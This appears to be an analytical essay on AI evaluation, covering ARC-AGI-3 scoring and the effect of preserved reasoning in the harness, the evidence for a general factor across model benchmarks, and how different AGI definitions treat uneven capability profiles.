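Level score = (human actions / model actions)², with an upper limit of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for the level. The foundation stops a run after five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score for finishing a level is about 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, matching the human baseline, would score 1/21, or 4.8%.

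The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at release, so they rarely finished even the first level, or did so very slowly. These scores don't show that the models played worse than random, because random play would also score close to zero. The designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it less than about once in 10,000 tries, though they made some exceptions for first levels.

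#### What counts as human level

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who tried the games without practice. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the human baseline. In April 2026, it switched to the median player and raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. The two changes added about half a percentage point to both human and model scores, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

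The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In the published counts for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. The median for each level includes only players who completed that level, so a score of 100% corresponds to finishing every level at a typical finisher's pace. An average member of the public would score considerably less.

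#### Text or images

*ARC-AGI-3* describes each screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours, but it doesn't specify whether models receive the grid as text or as an image. This matters for a claim about multimodal models, because other experiments show how much the input format can change a score.

The foundation argues that perception was not what held models back. It cites results from a Duke University harness that let a model run code on the game's history. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. The model could clearly get the information it needed from the screens, but the code may have extracted some of it. On another game, the same model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

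### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness gives every model the same short prompt and carries its written reply forward to the next turn. The model's hidden reasoning does not carry over, so it has to decide what to put in that reply. The host in the hangman experiments had the same problem, because it had a record of the conversation but not of the reasoning behind it.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
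|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Reasoning preserved |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not labelled |

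ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) called the July score of 30.2% a new record. Six weeks later, the record under the same harness had doubled. Better models must account for most of that rise, though developers may also have trained them on similar games. ARC Prize believes such training happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier benchmarks in the series.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the higher of Astra's two scores comes from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the input. The model was the same for both scores, so training can't explain the difference. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

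| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of effort setting changed the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by about 3 with preserved reasoning. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped Astra much more than thinking longer about each move. On the games it solved under both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with preserved reasoning, presumably because it did not have to work things out again.

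The bottom row is harder to explain this way, because the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain may have come from keeping a longer record of the conversation. The experiment preserved hidden reasoning and lengthened the record at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The new harness gave Astra no rules, goals or solutions.

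At maximum effort with preserved reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games are short, predictable and closed-ended compared with the real world.

For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its 99.95% for the GPT-6 family must come from the harness that preserves reasoning, since Astra scored only 62.7% with the standard one. The scores near 100% may therefore measure what the newest models do with this kind of help, so a direct comparison with the 30.2% from July would be unreliable.

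Many smaller and open-weight models still score close to zero. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model scored 5.8% in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November, although it solved 81.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark, which shows worked examples on a fixed page. Inferring a rule from examples is evidently not enough for a game in which the player must find the examples, choose a goal and keep track of both. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, so we can't tell how much of these models' difficulty comes from lost reasoning.

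### Does the harness count as part of the system?

One could object that a system that needs an aid lacks part of the ability. A person who can find the way only with someone else's map does not know the way. By this argument, Astra's real score is 62.7%, and the software around it accounts for the rest.

The ARC Prize Foundation takes this view of harnesses designed for its games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that future general systems will not need such "task-specific external handholding". People who build a harness put their own understanding of the games into it, so the score measures their intelligence along with the model's. The developers of the Duke harness, for example, worked with three public games, and its success did not carry over to every other game.

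The argument is weaker when the aid contains no information about the task. Preserved reasoning, for example, would be just as useful for fixing a program or planning a trip. It also makes the comparison with people more equal, because the human players had no notepad but remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation now reports scores from the standard harness, to compare models under identical conditions, and scores from runs with the developer's own tools, to learn what a model can do with them. It still believes that a general intelligence should be able to succeed with the standard harness.

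The line between a model and its harness also moves over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to existing models, and developers later trained models to do it on their own. Under a rule that counts only what is inside the model, that reasoning would have been an aid at first and an ability a few years later.

Taking good notes is itself an ability. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) describes notes in the prompt as the model's paper and pencil, and reports that they helped models keep track of their position, the places they had explored and their next moves. Plain language models did worse on these mazes than people, even people without a notepad. People evidently keep more of the puzzle in their heads than a plain model does, so the missing memory is a real deficit when the claim is about the model alone.

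However, this is a deficit of memory, and the original claim was about reasoning. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence about reasoning, because the model still had to discover every rule and goal for itself. The 62.7% measures how well the model's written notes can replace the reasoning it loses between moves, which is a narrower question but useful to anyone who has to run the model without preserved reasoning.

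## Whether memory and reasoning rise together across models

Finding out whether models with better memory also tend to reason better requires comparing different models. Giving a model a memory aid can show what limits it on one task, but not whether the two abilities rise together across models. The answer matters to anyone who wants to predict one of a model's scores from another.

Whether memory and reasoning rise together across models is a separate question from whether each model is uneven. In OmniPlay, all six models were uneven in the same direction, scoring at least 66 points higher on the hard mazes than on rule discovery. Yet the models that did better in the mazes also tended to do better at rule discovery, with a correlation of about 0.55. Both findings can hold because the unevenness comes from comparing each model with people, while the correlation comes from comparing the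 models with each other.

The human baseline doesn't affect the correlation between memory and any other ability, because changing it scales every model's memory score by the same factor. If OmniPlay's human players had reproduced every hard memory sequence perfectly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory score would have been 79 instead of 399, and no model would have looked superhuman.

### The correlation in OmniPlay's scores

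To calculate the correlation between memory and strategy on the hard level, we subtract the six-model average from each score and multiply each model's two differences together.

| Model | Memory, difference from average | Strategy, difference from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 320.6 | 72.4 | 23,203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 39.4 | 112 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | −80.3 | −3.9 | 316 |
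| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | −81.1 | −36.6 | 2,970 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | −81.1 | −6.8 | 554 |
| VITA-1.5 | −81.1 | −64.3 | 5,215 |

The products add up to about 32,370. The squared differences add up to 128,972 for memory and 12,330 for strategy, which gives:

Correlation = 32,370 / √(128,972 × 12,330) ≈ 0.81

Gemini 2.5 Pro alone accounts for 72% of that fraction's numerator. Leaving the model out has very different effects at the three levels.

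| Level | All six models | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.59 | −0.70 |
| Medium | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Hard | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The negative correlations depend on one or two models with much higher memory scores than the rest, so they don't mean that better memory makes planning worse. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other models' memory scores on the easy and medium levels lie within 5 points of each other, or about one standard error. The correlation on the hard level remains without Pro only because Gemini 2.5 Flash scores far above the others. The four open-weight models differ by less than a point on hard memory, too little to show any relationship.

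With six models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0 to 0.98. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that no model lies as far from the others as Gemini 2.5 Pro does. The scores support the claim that the two commercial models were better than the four small ones at both tasks, but they don't show whether, among equally strong models, those with better memory also plan better.

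Four of the six models scored higher on hard memory than on hard strategy, but Qwen-2.5-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 did the opposite, so the models do not all share the same uneven profile. In the 2024 Wechsler results, by contrast, all six multimodal models scored far higher on working memory than on perceptual reasoning, but the correlation between the two indices is about −0.08. Most scores were near the top of the memory scale and the bottom of the reasoning scale, so there was little variation to correlate.

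### How researchers extract a general factor

With many models and tests, researchers can ask whether one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. A common method is principal component analysis, which works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1.
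3. Find the weights that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This total is the first principal component.
4. Divide its variance by the number of tests to get the share of variation it explains.
5. Repeat the analysis on random or shuffled scores to see how large a component chance would produce.

If the first component is much larger than chance would produce and every test has a positive weight, researchers call it a general factor. When all the tests correlate equally, its share has a simple formula, in which k is the number of tests and r is the correlation between them:

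Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For OmniPlay's two hard tasks, this gives (1 + 0.81) / 2, or about 90%. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests, because two completely unrelated tests would give 50% and five would give 20%.

Psychologists usually prefer factor analysis, which treats some of the variation in each test's scores as specific to that test. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis does not separate out this variation. If an oddly worded prompt lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, the error can end up in the estimate of their general ability.

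### Studies that find a general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024) carried out an early large study, *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*. As Kearns recounts, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They expected separate factors resembling human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the data. One factor influenced every test and explained about 66% of the variation. They concluded that the scores were better described as achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, than as intelligence.

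Later studies used other models and tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed widely used benchmarks and then its own tests. Kearns used 19 tasks from one benchmark of difficult text problems. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed its own benchmark collection in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

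| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation the tests share |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The percentages come from different methods and aren't directly comparable. Krakauer notes that the general factor in human test scores typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, which makes AI models look more one-dimensional than people. But the 19 models range from Llama 2 to the much stronger o1-preview, and a sample of people ranging from toddlers to professors would also produce an unusually large general factor.

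The number of factors also varies between studies. In 2023, Burnell and three co-authors analysed 29 models and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these differences to the choice of tests and models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted well, but scores on some tests remained related after the researchers accounted for it. For example, models that did better than expected at common-sense sentence completion tended to do worse than expected on a test of resisting popular falsehoods.

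#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that models' rankings on different benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.73. Rankings correlate almost as strongly between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (a median of 0.68), as between benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI uses models tested on several to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. For example, if models that score 80% on one benchmark score only 30% on another, the second is harder. Epoch AI can then place a model tested only on the harder benchmark on the same scale as one tested only on the easier benchmark.

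The index is useful for ranking models and tracking progress after individual benchmarks reach their ceiling. Like any single total, it can't show whether a model's abilities are uneven or whether it outperforms people at a particular task.

#### Multimodal models

Most of these studies concern language benchmarks, but *M3GIA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 multimodal models and 480 people on five abilities. It reports that models good at one ability were often good at the others.

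In their results, all six commercial models compared less favourably with people in reasoning than in reading and writing, yet the correlation between the two abilities across the models is about 0.92. GPT-4o scored 79.6 on reading and writing, slightly above the human average of 78.1, but only 50.1 on reasoning, where people averaged 69.7. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, scored lower on both, with 57.9 and 33.1. These models are long out of date, and six is again a small number.

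Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast in newer models. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, average scores on their three neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. But only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight, this relationship was near zero or negative. The two kinds of test can therefore rank models similarly even when the models differ from people in what they find difficult.

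### Shared ancestry, size and release date

A factor analysis of people normally treats each person as a separate case, but AI models are much more closely related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and notes that many were modified or merged versions of a few originals. Uploading 50 slightly altered copies of a model adds 50 cases to the sample but little new information. The results then look more precise than they are, and popular model families influence them too much.

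Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies of models, which helps, but models from different companies still share training data and methods. Even so, Hardy and colleagues found good evidence of a general factor after allowing for several of these influences. Their preferred statistical model, which combines the general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark, predicted held-out answers better than one with a general factor alone.

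Memory and reasoning can rise together across models even if neither depends on the other, because larger and newer models tend to be better at most things. Similarly, newer cars tend to have both better brakes and better radios, although a better radio doesn't improve braking.

Much of the agreement between tests remained in two studies that adjusted for these influences. When Kearns adjusted each score for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The correlations among Krakauer's adjusted scores averaged 0.71, and the formula above gives the same share, (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 ≈ 77%.

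Kearns also argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, but the evidence is mixed. Size accounted for 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor, a large share but less than half. When Kearns adjusted for size and put scores on a curved scale in the final analysis, the dominant factor split into two large factors and a smaller one. But nearly the same split appeared with the curved scale alone, so the change of scale seems to have caused it, rather than the adjustment for size.

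One could also argue for leaving the effect of size in. If adding parameters improves both memory and reasoning, size is one reason the two rise together, and a buyer choosing between a small model and a large one can use that fact. Adjusting for size shows only whether memory and reasoning rise together among models of the same size.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived, with its share of the variation across four tests falling from 92% to 64%. The lower figure comes from only four models. With four models and four tests, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even in random data, and usually explains much more. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a change.

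### Abilities that the tests leave out

A general factor can describe only the abilities its tests measure, and those tests often leave out memory. Song and colleagues excluded it because a model's memory depends heavily on external tools such as databases. Their study covers reasoning well, but it can't show whether memory and reasoning rise together in multimodal models.

In the task closest to a working memory test in Kearns's set, models track objects as people swap them. In the analysis with one dominant factor, performance on this task depended most on the second factor, which explained 16% of the shared variation. This suggests that tracking changing information may be partly separate from the other skills tested, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one task.

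Haznitrama and colleagues tested spatial working memory with a task in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. People did worse when they had to remember their earlier moves, while several models did badly with images even though the full history was in their input. As with digit span, the test therefore measures partly different abilities in people and models.

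Scores on their test of visual pattern reasoning correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so this ability seems to fall outside the general factor. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

The lack of an ability is even harder to detect when every model shares it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. If every model in a study scored zero on a test, the scores would not vary, so researchers could not correlate them with anything. They would have to drop the test, and the general factor would look just as strong without it. The same would happen if every model got full marks.

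One reply is that benchmarks already cover a wide range of tasks and scores on them still correlate. As a stricter check, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual test that models have not trained on and seeing whether scores on it follow the general factor. However, outsiders can rarely confirm that a test is new to a model. Researchers also pay more attention to tests that leading models fail, so well-known tests may not be typical.

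### A factor across models and a mechanism within one

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a general factor. In the "deep" one, training raises a single underlying ability that improves performance on many tasks. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, so even a strong general factor does not show that a model has a single general ability.

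Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent explanation in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models that score high on it are relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that work on one ability doesn't automatically improve the others. Epoch AI treats the evidence as weak because the component is barely larger than chance would produce.

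Krakauer looks for separate mechanisms by subtracting the general factor and examining the remaining correlations between tests. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer interprets some of them as real trade-offs between kinds of ability. But because the five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting the general factor would by itself produce an average of about −0.25. What remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on some tests has to be below zero on others.

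Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators can measure how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks without assuming a hidden trait called intelligence. An engineer can test whether a robot can play handball, badminton and polo, for example, without supposing that it has "athletic intelligence". On this view, a general factor is a useful summary of scores, and its cause remains an open question.

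To learn whether better memory improves a model's reasoning, researchers have to change its memory and measure the effect on its reasoning, because a correlation across models can't provide the same evidence. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison of GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning came close to such a test for one model.

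## What definitions of general intelligence make of an uneven profile

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People who use the term disagree about how much a serious weakness should count against a system with great strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro's OmniPlay scores are a convenient test case because they range from 28.4 in rule discovery to 399.2 in the hard memory game, on a scale where human experts score 100. Whether the model scores above or below human level overall depends on the rule for combining its ten scores.

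### One profile, several totals

| Rule | Ten tasks weighted equally | Four games weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 124 | 108 |
| Geometric mean | 101 | 85 |
| Mean with a cap of 100 on each score | 87 | 77 |
| Harmonic mean | 83 | 65 |
| Minimum | 28 | 28 |

The right-hand column uses each game's average across its levels: 97.5 for navigation, 223.4 for memory, 28.4 for rule discovery and 83.2 for strategy.

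In a plain mean, a point gained on one task makes up for a point lost on any other. Gemini's hard memory score is 299 points above human level, while its shortfalls on the seven tasks where it scored below 100 add up to only 129 points, so one memory game more than offsets them all. The mean also depends on how badly people did in that game. If the human players had done as well on the hard level as on the easy one, Gemini's hard memory score would have been 113 and its mean 95 instead of 124, with no change in the model.

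The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. Gemini's best score is about four times human level and its worst is a little over a quarter of human level, so the two nearly cancel out. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, which gives low scores even more influence. The minimum rule counts only the lowest score, so higher scores can't make up for it.

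Capping scores at human level removes credit for performance beyond that level, but strengths below the cap can still offset weaknesses. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a version of this rule for its interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that takes people 20 actions and that an AI finishes in 2 by exploiting a flaw. Without a cap, that one level would dominate the average. A second limit prevents efficiency from making up for unfinished levels, so a system that completes only four levels of a five-level game can score at most 67%, however few actions it uses.

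An average score also depends on how tasks are weighted. OmniPlay has three memory tasks and one rule-discovery task, so a mean over tasks counts memory three times as heavily as rule discovery. Weighting the games equally lowers the geometric mean from just above human level to well below it.

### Breadth without deep gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They give ten abilities equal weight to prioritise breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so superhuman memory earns no extra points.

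Their framework uses different rules to measure progress and to define AGI. The total score works like a capped mean, so good mathematics can offset poor vision. But only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and a system reaches 100% only with full marks for every ability. This makes the definition as strict as one based on the system's lowest score.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. The comparison applies because most real tasks use several abilities at once. Following a film, for instance, takes hearing, sight and working memory.

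Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the lenient part of the framework. On this view, a general system needs adequate competence in every essential ability, and a plain mean can hide the complete lack of one. Fourati's alternative puts the familiar averages on a single scale:

Combined score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the ability scores, n is the number of scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the plain mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati considers both the plain mean and the minimum too extreme, because the plain mean hides severe deficits and the minimum changes only when the weakest ability improves. The proposed measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1.

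| Model | Plain mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati's 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati gets the 16 in this table by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with one point out of 100 would give a geometric mean of about 39. One point is well within the error of any test of memory, so the 16 mostly reflects the choice of replacement number, and the 24 reflects it to some extent.

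The measure is also very sensitive to the lowest score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 on storage instead of 0 but is otherwise identical. Its plain mean would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Such a large increase makes sense if storage is the bottleneck, but less sense if the zero comes from a fault in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ten OmniPlay scores have a mean of about 52, but two of them are slightly negative because the model left out the first icon in each sequence. With Fourati's treatment of such scores, its geometric mean would be below 4.

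The results of strict rules also depend on how finely researchers divide abilities. An ordinary average of the parts of reasoning gives GPT-5 a score of 70%. Fourati's geometric means give 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal weights, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which makes up only a tenth of the reasoning score.

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores of about 10% and 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. A year later, the small model Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2 but very badly on ARC-AGI-3, so its profile was far from balanced. Fourati's better argument is that human abilities tend to rise together and limit one another. Researchers would need to test AI systems to find out whether a missing ability limits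 them in the same way.

### Learning efficiency

The ARC Prize Foundation considers a system generally intelligent if it can learn anything people can learn, and just as efficiently. The idea goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who later co-founded the organisation. The paper proposes judging a system by how efficiently it gains new skills, not by how well it performs particular tasks. For example, a program can become superhuman at Go through enormous practice and still be unable to learn any other game.

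By Chollet's definition, Gemini's score of 399.2 is weak evidence of intelligence, because reproducing a displayed sequence requires no new skill. Gemini did worst at rule discovery, the game that comes closest to testing intelligence as he defines it.

The foundation also objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence", arguing in *ARC-AGI-3* that the pattern is less mysterious than it sounds. Models reason well where their training covered the subject and a computer could check the answers, and much less well elsewhere. People's reasoning, by contrast, is not limited to subjects they know. If this explanation is right, an uneven profile mainly shows where developers had suitable data and a reason to invest.

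The foundation made this argument in spring 2026, when the leading models scored below 1% on its new games. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result in September weakens the argument, because Astra had to work out each game's rules for itself. Its training may have included similar games, however. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than people, but with its reasoning preserved, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline.

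Even so, the foundation does not regard the result as proof of AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof, though critics could still call this moving the goalposts, and the foundation itself describes the gap it measures as a moving target. Its position is also logically sound. A single counterexample can refute a claim about *any* skill a human can acquire, but no finite series of tests can establish it. The most one could do is keep looking for skills that people learn easily and the system does not, until no more turn up.

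The games also leave out much of what people mean by learning, such as building on months of earlier lessons in a language or a trade. The designers meant people to finish each game within about 20 minutes, so a system can do well without remembering anything for a week. Memory does not appear in the definition, but a system without long-term storage could hardly meet it.

### Generality without "intelligence"

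Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality directly. They separate three assumptions that are often made together: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is enough to represent intelligence, and that a real underlying trait explains success. They keep only the first, and define generality as a system's expected performance when tasks occur with given probabilities.

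This definition needs no human baseline or theory of the mind, but someone still has to choose the probabilities. For an uneven system, that choice can decide the result. Gemini's total would be very different for a user who mostly transcribes than for one who mostly finds rules.

Dhar and colleagues then object to relying on any mean, because two systems can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. They therefore turn to a measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021, which separates how general a system is from how capable it is. The measure starts from a curve, ψ(h), which shows the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. A general system in this sense solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. A weak system can be just as general as a strong one if its success rate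 falls just as sharply at a lower difficulty.

In Dhar and colleagues' version, generality is 1/S, where S is the spread of the system's successes:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty at which the system succeeds. Unfortunately, this formula does not behave as the description says it should. It lowers the score of a system that masters harder tasks, because its successes then cover a wider range. Dividing by the area under the curve does not fix the problem. A formula that does fit the description measures how far the curve departs from a clean cut-off:

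Departure² = 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − (∫ ψ(h) dh)²

A perfectly general system has a departure of 0. The area under the curve, ∫ ψ(h) dh, can then serve as the measure of capability. Four made-up systems show the difference:

| System | Capability (area) | Generality as 1/S | Departure from a clean cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 0.43 | 0 |
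| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Solves only tasks between difficulties 2 and 4 | 2 | 1.22 | 2.83 |

By 1/S, the system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 is the least general of the four, and the one that fails every easy task ties for most general. The corrected formula rates both systems with a clean difficulty cut-off as perfectly general and the system that fails the easy tasks as the least general.

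Applying this idea to Gemini requires a single scale of difficulty for all the games, and separating generality from capability doesn't determine which scale to use. If difficulty means difficulty for people, Gemini resembles the system in the bottom row. It did well on 15-icon sequences, where people earned a fifth of the points, but completed only one in five of the rule-discovery rounds, while people completed them all. If difficulty means the amount of computing a task requires, copying a sequence may count as easy, and Gemini's failures would then follow the order of difficulty more closely.

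### Human-level intelligence despite the gaps

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) argue that AI already has human-level intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*. According to Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth, or ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those fields. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, humanlike thinking or superhuman abilities.

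They weigh the evidence in three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries

They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because few people reach it. On their rule, a gap does not disqualify a system if people with comparable gaps count as intelligent. For example, the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody took his physical limitations as a lack of intelligence. The same rule applies to models' invented facts, since people also have false memories and biases.

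*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* contains the longer version of a reply to *Nature* that Marcus wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on even a broad collection of benchmarks does not demonstrate it. Developers can train on test-like material, and a model that does well on a test may fail when conditions change slightly.

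The three also argue that identical answers can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from those that didn't, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but few would take this as evidence of abstract reasoning. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as people, but they stayed confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people were more cautious.

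Defenders of the Comment can reply that we also judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without seeing how their minds work. Researchers also don't understand the inner workings of language models well enough to show that some necessary process is missing. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The argument from process is therefore a reason to test more widely, including in situations where a shortcut would give a different answer from real understanding, but it is not enough on its own to show that a model lacks general intelligence.

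The argument about unfamiliar situations is weaker now than it was in early 2026, because Astra's scores on games with unknown rules are the kind of evidence Marcus and his co-authors said was missing. They could fairly object, though, that short, predictable games are still a benchmark.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) traces the disagreement to the question itself, objecting that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the terms were interchangeable. If human-level intelligence is a collection of abilities without a common level, there is no single answer to whether an uneven system is human-level. The system is above human level at some things and below it at others, and calling it human-level overall adds no information.

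### Are people uneven too?

The case for tolerating gaps in AI abilities relies heavily on the fact that people have gaps too. The essay *intelligence is jagged* argues that humans also have strengths and weaknesses, but in different areas from AI. That is true, but whether a gap is tolerable also depends on its size.

OmniPlay's human baseline is an average of several players, set to 100 on every task, so it does not show how uneven each player's abilities are. A fair comparison would put one model's profile beside one person's. Bie and colleagues did not publish individual players' profiles, but they report in the earlier version of their paper that players' averages typically varied by less than 8% of the mean. A typical player would therefore score within about 15 points of 100 on each task, compared with Gemini's range of 28 to 399. OmniPlay's players were all experienced gamers, so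 scores from a group with more varied experience would probably vary more, though hardly as much as Gemini's.

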